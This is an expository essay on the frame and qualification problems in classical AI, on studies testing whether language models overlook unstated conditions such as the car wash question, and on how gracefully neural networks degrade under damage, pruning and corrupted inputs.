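| The one abnormality | the shot ends his life | the gun unloads during the wait |

Circumscription accepts only histories from which no abnormality can be removed. Each of the two histories here has one abnormality, which can't be removed without violating an axiom, so circumscription accepts both. The program can conclude only what they have in common, that the man ends up alive or dead, which is technically correct but useless. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other logics for default reasoning, one of which McDermott had helped to invent.

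Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun would then stay loaded through the wait, because the shot is a later abnormality than the unloading. Vladimir Lifschitz modified circumscription so that it could prioritize avoiding earlier abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott criticized this general approach because they thought the preference for late abnormalities determined the answer, and the logic merely restated that preference after people had decided which answer they wanted.

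Preferring explanations that put off abnormalities for as long as possible can also give the wrong answer. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* describes a "murder mystery" in which Fred is dead after a shot followed by a wait, but nobody knows whether the gun was loaded. The natural inference is that it was. Putting off the abnormality instead implies that the gun was empty and Fred died during the wait. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, therefore limited the method to predicting the future from the present, with no information about how things turned out.

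Hanks and McDermott claimed that the existing logics were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning. A reviewer of their 1987 journal article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, judged that claim unproved at best and doubted whether their axioms described the problem correctly.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what the subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". It uses successor-state axioms, one for each property, which list everything that can make the property true or false:

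F holds after action a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before a and a does not make F false

For the gun, the axiom might be that it is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it stays loaded and the shot kills. The domain with 20 actions and 50 properties now needs 50 such axioms instead of 1,000 separate ones, and ordinary monotonic logic can handle them.

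The method does not need default reasoning because its axioms treat the list of causes as complete. According to *EECS 3401 Lecture 16* (Batusov, 2020), a computer can generate the frame axioms mechanically if a specialist has written a complete set of effect axioms and some further assumptions hold. If the specialist forgot that an accomplice can remove the bullets, the program will prove that the victim dies. Someone must then rewrite the axiom, whereas a default rule would need only an added exception.

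A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect consequences. Several solutions now handle these well enough for research in logic-based AI, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Murray Shanahan's 1997 book among other work, calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". These solutions let researchers state briefly what an action does not change and draw the right conclusions from that, but they don't guarantee that the list of effects is complete.

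### Elaboration tolerance

A program may represent one problem correctly and be useless for a slightly different one. McCarthy called the missing quality elaboration tolerance, the ability to accept changes to a representation without starting over. Ideally, a builder could add a sentence about the change, as they would when explaining it to a person. McCarthy compared the alternative, finding and altering the right formula inside the program, to "education by brain surgery".

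McCarthy collected about twenty variants of the missionaries puzzle to test this. In one, everybody has a hat, which should make no difference. Another has four missionaries and four cannibals, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. In a third, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and the puzzle can still be solved. Amarel's three digits are a poor way to represent most of these variants. They do not distinguish one missionary from another, so they cannot record who can row. They also leave out the far bank, on the assumption that anyone missing from the near bank must be there. That assumption fails in the variant where three missionaries alone with a cannibal convert him, because the number of missionaries is no longer fixed.

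A representation with separate sentences about people, places and actions is easier to extend. Adding a bridge, for instance, requires only some additional sentences. But McCarthy knew of no formalism that could accommodate even most of the variants, and wrote that the goal of matching the flexibility of English had not been achieved.

People adapt to such changes easily, though not always correctly. McCarthy first wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee showed that five of each could, and McCarthy added a correction in 2003. He understood the altered puzzle but still got the answer wrong, so a wrong answer to a variant does not by itself show that a system has failed to represent the change.

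The first half of McCarthy's definition of brittleness, that programs are hard to extend, describes a lack of elaboration tolerance. Elaboration tolerance differs from insensitivity to irrelevant changes, which concerns only cases like the hats, where the answer should stay the same. Most of the other variants matter because they may change the answer.

### How does a reasoner find what is relevant?

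Philosophers took up a broader form of the frame problem, which Hayes called "the whole pudding". Dennett introduces it with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery. Its memory includes the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that the bomb will come along. The second, R1D1, works out the consequences of its plan before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

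R1 fails to make an inference that one more axiom could supply. More knowledge would not solve the other two robots' problem. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the moving wagon. R1D1 still has to find that number in time among countless others, such as the probability that the wheels will make noise or that no elephants are present.

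Jerry Fodor thought this difficulty might defeat any attempt to explain human thought as computation. When someone acts, they need to revise some of their beliefs, and Fodor argued that no belief can be ruled out in advance, because anything might be relevant to anything else. Checking every belief would take too long, but checking only the relevant ones requires a way to identify them, and relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus added that a program would need to recognise which context it was in, using features that were relevant only in some wider context, which it would also have to recognise, and so on without end.

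One reply is to update only the facts an action obviously changes and leave the rest alone. Drew McDermott pointed out that most programs do this. It is fast, but a program that updates only the location of a moved cup will have the wrong location for a spoon inside it. McDermott argued that people miss consequences too, as novice chess players do. Fodor answered that human fallibility does not explain how people decide when to stop looking for consequences, which they usually do rather well.

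Another reply is that a process can search an enormous store of information quickly. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, without reading billions of pages one by one. But the user chooses the search terms, so the engine doesn't have to work out what to look up. Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested that in the brain, many specialised processes judge relevance in parallel, and the most relevant contributions are combined in a shared workspace. No central process then has to examine everything, though each specialised process still needs some way of judging relevance.

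Fodor's argument is convincing against a reasoner that must be certain it has missed nothing, but much less so against one that only has to be right most of the time, since people evidently reason that way. It also relies heavily on the assumption that thinking consists of inferences over sentence-like beliefs. Some philosophers argue that neural networks face the same problem, but a network does not have to scan a list of sentences to use what it has learned.

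Fodor also argued that the law of inertia depends on the choice of properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so most actions no longer leave most things unchanged. The example is artificial, but the choice of properties matters in practice. McCarthy noted that circumscription gives different results for the same facts depending on the predicates used to state them. And no default rule can make death an exception in a program that has no term for death, such as MYCIN.

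### Which kinds of brittleness follow

Both problems help to explain failure without warning. Under a default rule, the program concludes that nothing is wrong because it finds no sign of trouble. If the boat has a defect that nobody thought to describe, the program is in the same state as it would be if the boat were sound, so nothing inside it could serve as a warning. Facts that persist by default have the same weakness, as with the spoon that is no longer in the cupboard.

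A builder can avoid these silent errors by making the program prove every condition before it acts, but then it will hardly ever act. Default rules let the program reach an answer without that proof, at some loss of safety. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often unlisted exceptions occur and how much harm they do, so default rules may work very well for planning boat trips but be far too dangerous for writing prescriptions.

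Neither problem implies a sharp competence boundary. Unlisted exceptions can occur well inside a program's domain, such as a leak in an ordinary rowboat. If they become more common as cases become stranger, accuracy will fall as they accumulate, but the decline could be gradual. A cliff needs another cause, such as a category of cases for which the program has no suitable rules.

The two problems only partly explain poor transfer. A set of rules may fail in a new hospital because conditions that its writers took for granted do not hold there, but a drop in accuracy caused by a different make of scanner has little to do with missing exceptions. The two problems explain even less about sensitivity to irrelevant changes. McCarthy pointed out that circumscription can take irrelevant facts into account without harm, so a program that uses it should give the same plan whether or not the missionaries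 wear hats. Only testing can settle whether a system that learned from text instead of axioms would do the same.

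## Do language models still miss unstated conditions?

A language model does not face the frame problem in its original form, because nobody writes axioms for it. In the earlier painting example, a programmer had to state that moving an object does not change its colour. A language model learns something similar from its training text, in which things painted blue usually stay blue when carried outside. It also learns many of the conditions that actions depend on this way, because many people have written about leaking boats and missing oars.

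People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, so some conditions may be rare in the training text. Others may be well represented but still have too little influence on a particular answer. More knowledge would not fix this second problem, just as it would not have helped Dennett's robot R1D1, which was still proving irrelevant consequences of its plan when the bomb exploded.

### The car wash question

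In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The unstated condition is that the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance is a misleading cue because it would make walking the sensible choice for almost any other errand.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the distance changed to 100 metres. Jo tried six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), 20 times each. With no system prompt, the model recommended walking every time. Across all the prompts, about 70% of wrong answers treated the question as one about distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking,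 so most wrong answers gave the user no warning.

A ten-line prompt that told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR) raised the score from 0 to 17 out of 20. The "task" line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers, but about the person in the three wrong ones. When Jo supplied the relevant facts without STAR, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway, the model got only 6 out of 20 right. Making the model write down the goal therefore helped more than giving it the missing information.

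The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same STAR instructions on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 out of 20 for another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to be there.

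That explanation is plausible, because a language model continues from what it has already written. But the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and limited the length of its answers, and Jo did not test these features separately. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so its perfect score does not show that STAR was needed.

### Does the answer depend on the condition?

A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it favours driving in general. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by removing the condition that the car has to be there. For example, if the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer is to walk.

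They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them compute the probability of each answer directly:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and each additional 2.3 points multiplies the odds of walking by ten. Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six phrasings of the car wash question. Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on distance. A model that applied the condition would score below zero for the car wash at every distance.

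No model showed the flat curve that this would produce. The car wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, and it did not switch to driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres. The condition had some influence, but the short distance had more. Even the seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, which answered the car wash question correctly, had a similarly shaped curve. It barely favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer.

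These curves do not look like a knowledge cliff. In a broader test of 14 models, Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios, each with a weak, a medium and a strong version of the misleading cue. Average accuracy fell gradually as the cue grew stronger, from 84.3% with the weak version to 76.1% with the medium and 70.0% with the strong.

For a stricter test, CORE-100, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version, and the edit had to reverse it. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The test measures selectivity, which is how often a model chooses the option that the condition calls for (such as driving) when the condition applies, minus how often it chooses that option when the condition is gone. A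 model that always chose driving would score 100% on the original questions but have a selectivity of zero.

| | Chosen when the condition applies (correct) | Chosen when it does not (wrong) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

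(Selectivity comes from unrounded figures.)

All ten models more often acted as if an absent condition applied than missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually gave the same answer after the condition was removed. The models missed conditions most often when an object had to be at the destination, as a car does at a car wash. They chose correctly 73% of the time in these cases, against 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose driving 46% of the time on average.

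*BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers, also suggests that language models still miss unstated conditions. Unstated physical conditions were one of its two hardest categories, with an average accuracy of 40.0%, and the best model reached 73%. These figures are rough because the categories are small.

CORE-100 is also a partial test of what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. Replacing a couch with a lamp changes one word in the question, and a person adapts at once. The pairs also guard against memorised answers. The car wash question is now so well known that a model could have learned "drive" from discussions of it, but that answer is wrong for the gift card version. By this measure, the best models adapt to most small changes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro does so about as well as the raters.

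### Do better prompts fix it?

Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four of the models, telling them to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve prompt-model combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 percentage points more often, but its accuracy on the original questions barely changed, so a test of only those questions would have missed the damage.

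They did not test STAR, so it might do better. But its success on the car wash question is weak evidence that it would help with other questions, and no evidence about what it does when the condition is absent.

AI graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the original condition and had it mark answers. When the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it marked all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

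### Is the knowledge missing?

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that are impossible for a reason most people know, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each task included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem, and models did worse when there were more numbers. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, the tendency to work with prominent details and overlook an unstated requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and declined in only 54.8% of tasks. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that a strong model had failed, so these scores don't estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

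Some responses pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap, but their calculation omits the cases where it recognised the trap and correctly declined. With those cases included, their figures give a rate of about 56%. The same correction lowers Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 53.1% to about 17%.

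Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. This is convincing for the retested cases but hardly surprising, because the first responses had already mentioned the problem. The retest left out the responses that never mentioned it, where it is more plausible that the models lacked the knowledge.

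Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the unstated condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, though it may have relied partly on differences in wording between the two versions of a question. Li et al. also replaced some of each model's activity with activity from a prompt that stated the condition outright. This multiplied Qwen3-14B's odds of the right answer by about 600 but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Both models probably had the information but seem to use it differently to reach an answer, so the same fix may not work for both.

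### Keeping track of what actions change

Other tests come closer to the original problems about action. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gave 13 models the role of a city guide. The models received ten facts, such as a collapsing apartment building and mimosa in flower, and had to say which ones mattered for a route to the library. ChatGPT o3 did best, averaging 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored 10 or less.

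Oka suggests that the best models may be acquiring the abilities needed to handle the frame problem, but the test is too easy to support that. Dennett's robots had to find the relevant facts among countless others, whereas these models only had to sort a list of ten. Oka also ran a single prompt five times on each model and used ChatGPT 4o, one of the models under test, to grade the answers.

ActionReasoningBench, a 2025 benchmark, is more demanding. It describes small artificial worlds of trucks, crates and the like, and asks what is true after as many as 19 actions. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, used it with two other benchmarks to test GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and DeepSeek-V3. They sorted the typical errors by the classical problem that each resembles:

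- Frame problem: the model changed the state of objects that the action did not affect, or failed to update those that it did.
- Ramification problem (the difficulty of working out an action's indirect effects): after someone lifted one block off another, the model did not register that the lower block was now clear.
- Qualification problem: the model ignored conditions given in the prompt, or added conditions of its own.

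This failure only partly resembles the qualification problem, which arises because nobody can list every condition. Here the prompt listed the conditions, and the model still did not apply them.

Wu and Liu's method, ProRAC, calls the model separately for each action and makes it write out the whole state of the world each time. On questions about the effects of actions in one of these worlds, ProRAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.5% to 91.3%. In another world, where the starting description was a long list of connections between places, ProRAC lowered its accuracy at tracking the full state from 80% to 53.3%. Wu and Liu also found so many wrong labels in ActionReasoningBench that they suspected a systematic fault. They corrected the ones they found but could not check every question.

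Those models date from 2024, but the difficulty with preconditions persisted in late 2026. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluates four models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions to solve. The models usually failed to reach the goal, and their most common fault was taking an action whose preconditions did not hold. The most expensive prompting strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The paper recommends using a separate program to block impossible actions.

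Such a checker would help where people can write down all the rules, as in a puzzle or a warehouse. Elsewhere the qualification problem returns, because someone has to think of each condition. *SIMMER* (2026), a test of cooking plans, found that the most common hidden failure was losing track of states that spread by contact, as when a plan uses the same unwashed board for raw meat and then vegetables. Other plans omitted washing dirty eggshells before cracking them, a step that recipes rarely mention. A checker would accept both kinds of plan if nobody had given it a rule about contamination.

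### Are these fair tests?

One objection is that the car wash question breaks the norms of conversation. People usually ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already there. *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack post, replies that the same norms favour driving, because a listener should assume the ordinary situation unless told otherwise. Jo's first study is better evidence against the objection, because the model still passed only 6 times out of 20 when the prompt removed the ambiguity by placing the car in the driveway. The objection is stronger against Wu and colleagues' tasks, since someone who asks for a calculation about carrying water in a slotted spoon might well be posing a hypothetical.

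People also get the car wash question wrong, so a single wrong answer does not distinguish a language model from a person answering in a hurry. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had a survey firm ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Many of the other 28.5% may have clicked a button without thinking. The trained raters for CORE-100 did much better, but their scores are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

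Newer models often answer the original question correctly. In a later poll by Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all chose driving. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 did the same in another Opper poll with different wording. The outcome depends on which models are polled, since walking received 36 of 49 votes in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models.

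Claude Fable 5's answer called the problem "a classic trick question", so familiarity may have helped. A model that answers the original correctly may also still miss other unstated conditions. GPT-5.5 chose driving in Opper's poll, but it avoided the trap in only 45.5% of Wu and colleagues' tasks. CORE-100 would show whether the newer models also choose walking when they should, but it included none of the six named here.

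## Do neural networks degrade gracefully?

In the test by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell gradually as the misleading cue grew stronger. Neural networks have had a reputation for this kind of decline since the 1980s, when their advocates presented graceful degradation as an advantage over hand-written programs. The term covers two abilities that people often confuse, though a network can have either without the other. The first is to keep working, somewhat less well, after losing some of its parts. The second is to do so when its inputs are poor or unfamiliar.

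In the 1970s, David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, made graceful degradation a design principle. He wanted a process to deliver at least part of the answer when its input data were poor. For example, a vision program given only a rough description of a drawing should still be able to compute a rough three-dimensional shape from it. The principle applies to each answer separately, and each should become vaguer instead of wrong.

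### Knowledge spread over many connections

The argument about damage came from connectionists, researchers such as David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton who modelled thought with networks of simple units. They pointed out that one faulty instruction in a conventional program does nothing until the program reaches it, and then the whole process fails. In the brain, by contrast, performance seemed to decline gradually as more neurons in a region died, and no single neuron seemed essential. The connectionists thought this was because many neurons contribute to each result. An artificial network should tolerate damage in the same way if each piece of its knowledge is spread over many connections.

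One of their illustrations is a tiny network that links the sight of a rose to its smell, with four input units and four output units. Each output unit multiplies every input by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. In the trained network, all four contributions are the same size and push in the right direction:

0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1

Cutting one connection lowers the output to 0.75, and cutting two lowers it to 0.5, but the output still has the right sign. Blanking out an input has the same effect as cutting its connection, so this network degrades gracefully in both senses.

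The result depends on the contributions being about equal. Suppose they were 1.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which also add up to 1. Losing one of the small ones would barely matter, but losing the large one would leave −0.3, which has the wrong sign. If training rewards only correct outputs, equal contributions earn no more reward than these unequal ones.

### Lesions in a reading network

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a larger network to turn the spelling of 40 short words, such as "cat" and "mug", into their meanings. It had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as being found on farms. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. After training, they damaged the network by removing units or connections,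 or by adding noise to the weights. They counted an output as a word only if it was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other. Otherwise they recorded no response.

When they removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network still got 40% of the words right. It gave no response to the others, but in 91.7% of these cases its output was still closest to the right category out of five, such as animals or foods (chance would be 20%). In 87.5% it was closer to the right word than to the seven others in that category (chance would be 12.5%). This is close to the partial answer that Marr wanted. Other lesions produced wrong words, but these often resembled the right one in spelling or meaning, as "cot" and "dog" resemble "cat". People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make similar mistakes.

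However, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the damage. Removing 30% of the connections between the letter units and the intermediate units left only 35.3% of the words correct. Judging by the network's layout, that lesion removed about 84 of roughly 3,300 connections, whereas the lesion that left 40% correct removed about 1,000. The effects of damage also depended partly on chance. After one lesion, the network could still read 75% of the food words but no more than 34% of any other category. A second network with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, did not show this pattern.

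### Pruning a language model

Engineers now routinely damage networks by pruning them, because a model with fewer weights is cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually starting with the smallest. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues of transformers, the type of network behind language models. The study found that 30–50% of the weights could be removed without retraining, but that performance collapsed beyond a sharp threshold.

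The networks tolerate an impressive amount of pruning, but their performance then falls steeply, so they don't degrade gracefully. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the same pattern in expert systems, where the cause was unfamiliar problems rather than damage. Pruning is also a mild test because it removes the smallest weights, which tend to contribute least. Removing the same number at random would probably do more harm.

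A much smaller loss can ruin a model if it includes the wrong weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such weight, which they call a super weight, among the about seven billion in Llama-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step.

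| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its main signal restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one. That signal reaches later layers at the same strength whatever the prompt. One effect is to keep the probability of very common words low. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the signal recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so its loss explains only part of the damage. The researchers found between one and six super weights in each of the other models where they located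 any.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models. Five collapsed when the researchers removed the super weights that the 2024 paper had located. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing. The other five showed no measurable effect, and the researchers conclude that not every language model has this weakness. That conclusion is premature, because they simply removed the largest weights from these five. Llama-7B also survives the loss of weights larger than its super weight, so the five models may have super weights that nobody has found.

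The results for the larger OLMo-7B depended heavily on the test. Its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, yet its accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Picking the most likely of four answers is much easier than writing a sentence, so someone who looked only at the science test would think the model had degraded gracefully.

### Was the knowledge lost?

Knowledge can be widely distributed in a network that still depends on one part to function, so super weights may refute only half of the connectionist argument. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after deleting a super weight. A small patch to a single row of weights recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch worked through many weights rather than recreating the missing one. One row is far too small to hold everything the model had learned, so most of the knowledge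 must have survived in the other weights, where the damaged model could not use it.

A fault that wiped out a random 1% of Llama-7B's weights would have only a 1% chance of hitting the super weight. Averaged over many such faults, the extra damage from losing that weight would look small, even though the model would produce gibberish in the cases where the super weight was hit.

The same few values matter when engineers store weights at lower precision. If a block of weights between −1 and 1 is rounded to 16 evenly spaced values, those values are 0.13 apart, which keeps most of the detail. If the block also contains a weight of 10, the 16 values must span −1 to 10 and are 0.73 apart, so the ordinary weights are rounded to just four of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues avoid this by clipping the extreme weights before rounding and then restoring the super weight exactly. Simple rounding then worked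 on much larger blocks than engineers had previously thought practical. A small loss of precision in almost every weight is therefore tolerable if a handful of values are kept exact.

Low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones, which keeps the broad patterns and discards the fine detail. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that this badly distorted a layer's output whether or not the layer contained a super weight. To reproduce the weights faithfully, the thin tables would need to be well over half as wide as the original. For a square table, this would save no space, because two tables of half the width already take up as much space as the original. Important information seems to be spread through the fine detail, as the connectionists would expect, but this makes the model fragile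 when compression removes fine detail everywhere at once.

Some newer models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given word. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds a similar concentration in these models, which depend heavily on an extremely small number of experts.

### Noise, blur and fog in measured steps

Researchers test the other meaning of graceful degradation by leaving the network intact and making its inputs steadily worse. The standard test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity to the test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted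 into 1,000 categories. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, so the test measures how well they handle unfamiliar inputs.

For each corruption, a network's score is its total error as a percentage of the total error of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates at levels 1–5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1–5)

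This measure favors networks that are more accurate on clean images. A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error on clean images to compare only the declines. ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, scored 76.7 on the first measure and 105.0 on the second. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it was more accurate to begin with, and its accuracy fell slightly further. Larger and more elaborate networks declined less. ResNeXt-101 had a relative score of 80.1, so its decline was about a fifth smaller than AlexNet's.

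Neither score shows whether a network has a cliff, because both add up errors across the five levels. Error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% have the same total as 10, 10, 10, 60 and 60%. Researchers have to plot accuracy at each level to tell a gradual decline from a cliff.

### Lohn's case against calling deep networks brittle

Lohn plotted such curves in 2020 to test whether deep networks are brittle by his definition, meaning that they break easily outside their usual bounds. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ten levels of severity in each of ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large blank square, and many small ones. Even at the strongest level, a person could usually still make out the picture. Five standard networks then classified the images without retraining.

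Accuracy mostly declined over several levels of distortion instead of dropping at one. Under Gaussian blur, it fell in a nearly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Small blank squares scattered over the picture did more harm than one large square covering the same area. The networks also differed in which distortions they handled relatively well. For VGG-16 and VGG-19 it was changes in brightness, and for Inception and Xception it was noise.

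Lohn acknowledged that some of the curves fell more suddenly, but the scale affects how sudden a fall looks. With the large square, accuracy fell slowly and then faster, partly because each level lengthened the sides by the same amount, so the square at level 5 covered only a quarter of the area it covered at level 10. A more serious problem is that Lohn used a milder range for two kinds of noise because they impaired the networks more than they impaired people. Spreading ten levels over a shorter range makes any fall look gentler. Those two curves would have been steeper on a scale based on what people can still recognise.

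For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a program that turns recordings into text. The figures are word error rates, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
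| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

Lohn concluded that the program was less robust than people but that its decline was gradual and comparable in size to theirs. The claim about size is fair, but the results cannot show that the decline was gradual, because they come from separate collections of recordings with no scale for measuring the distance between them. The program's training data also included added noise and may have included some of the accents.

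Lohn also doubted whether the networks were reliable enough even on familiar inputs, given the failure rates that industries tolerate. In aviation these range from one failure in a thousand hours for minor systems to one in a billion for the most critical. The automotive standard ranges from one in a million hours for faults such as losing both rear lights to one in a hundred million for an airbag that goes off by accident.

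Holding a classifier to these limits treats each wrong label as a failure of the whole system. Lohn noted that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Two sensors that each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time would then both miss the same one once in 10,000 times. But two cameras in the same fog, or successive frames from one camera, are unlikely to fail independently. Lohn's warning about reliability is therefore sound for systems that rely on a single network. It is less convincing as a reason to avoid the word "brittle", because a part can be too unreliable for an aircraft and still get much worse outside its usual conditions.

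### How abrupt failures make a smooth curve

Lohn's curves are averages over 1,000 images, and an average can fall smoothly even if every failure is abrupt. For example, as fog thickens in 100 photographs, a classifier might identify each one correctly up to some level of fog and wrongly from then on. If ten photographs reach their limit at each of ten levels, accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 0. The curve would show a cliff only if most of the photographs had their limit at about the same level.

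Real classifiers can change their answers erratically as an image changes gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which each frame differs very slightly from the last. When the image's scale changed, ResNet-18 switched its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, an average of between four and five switches over 30 steps. An operator who knows only the average accuracy curve could not predict when the next switch will come.

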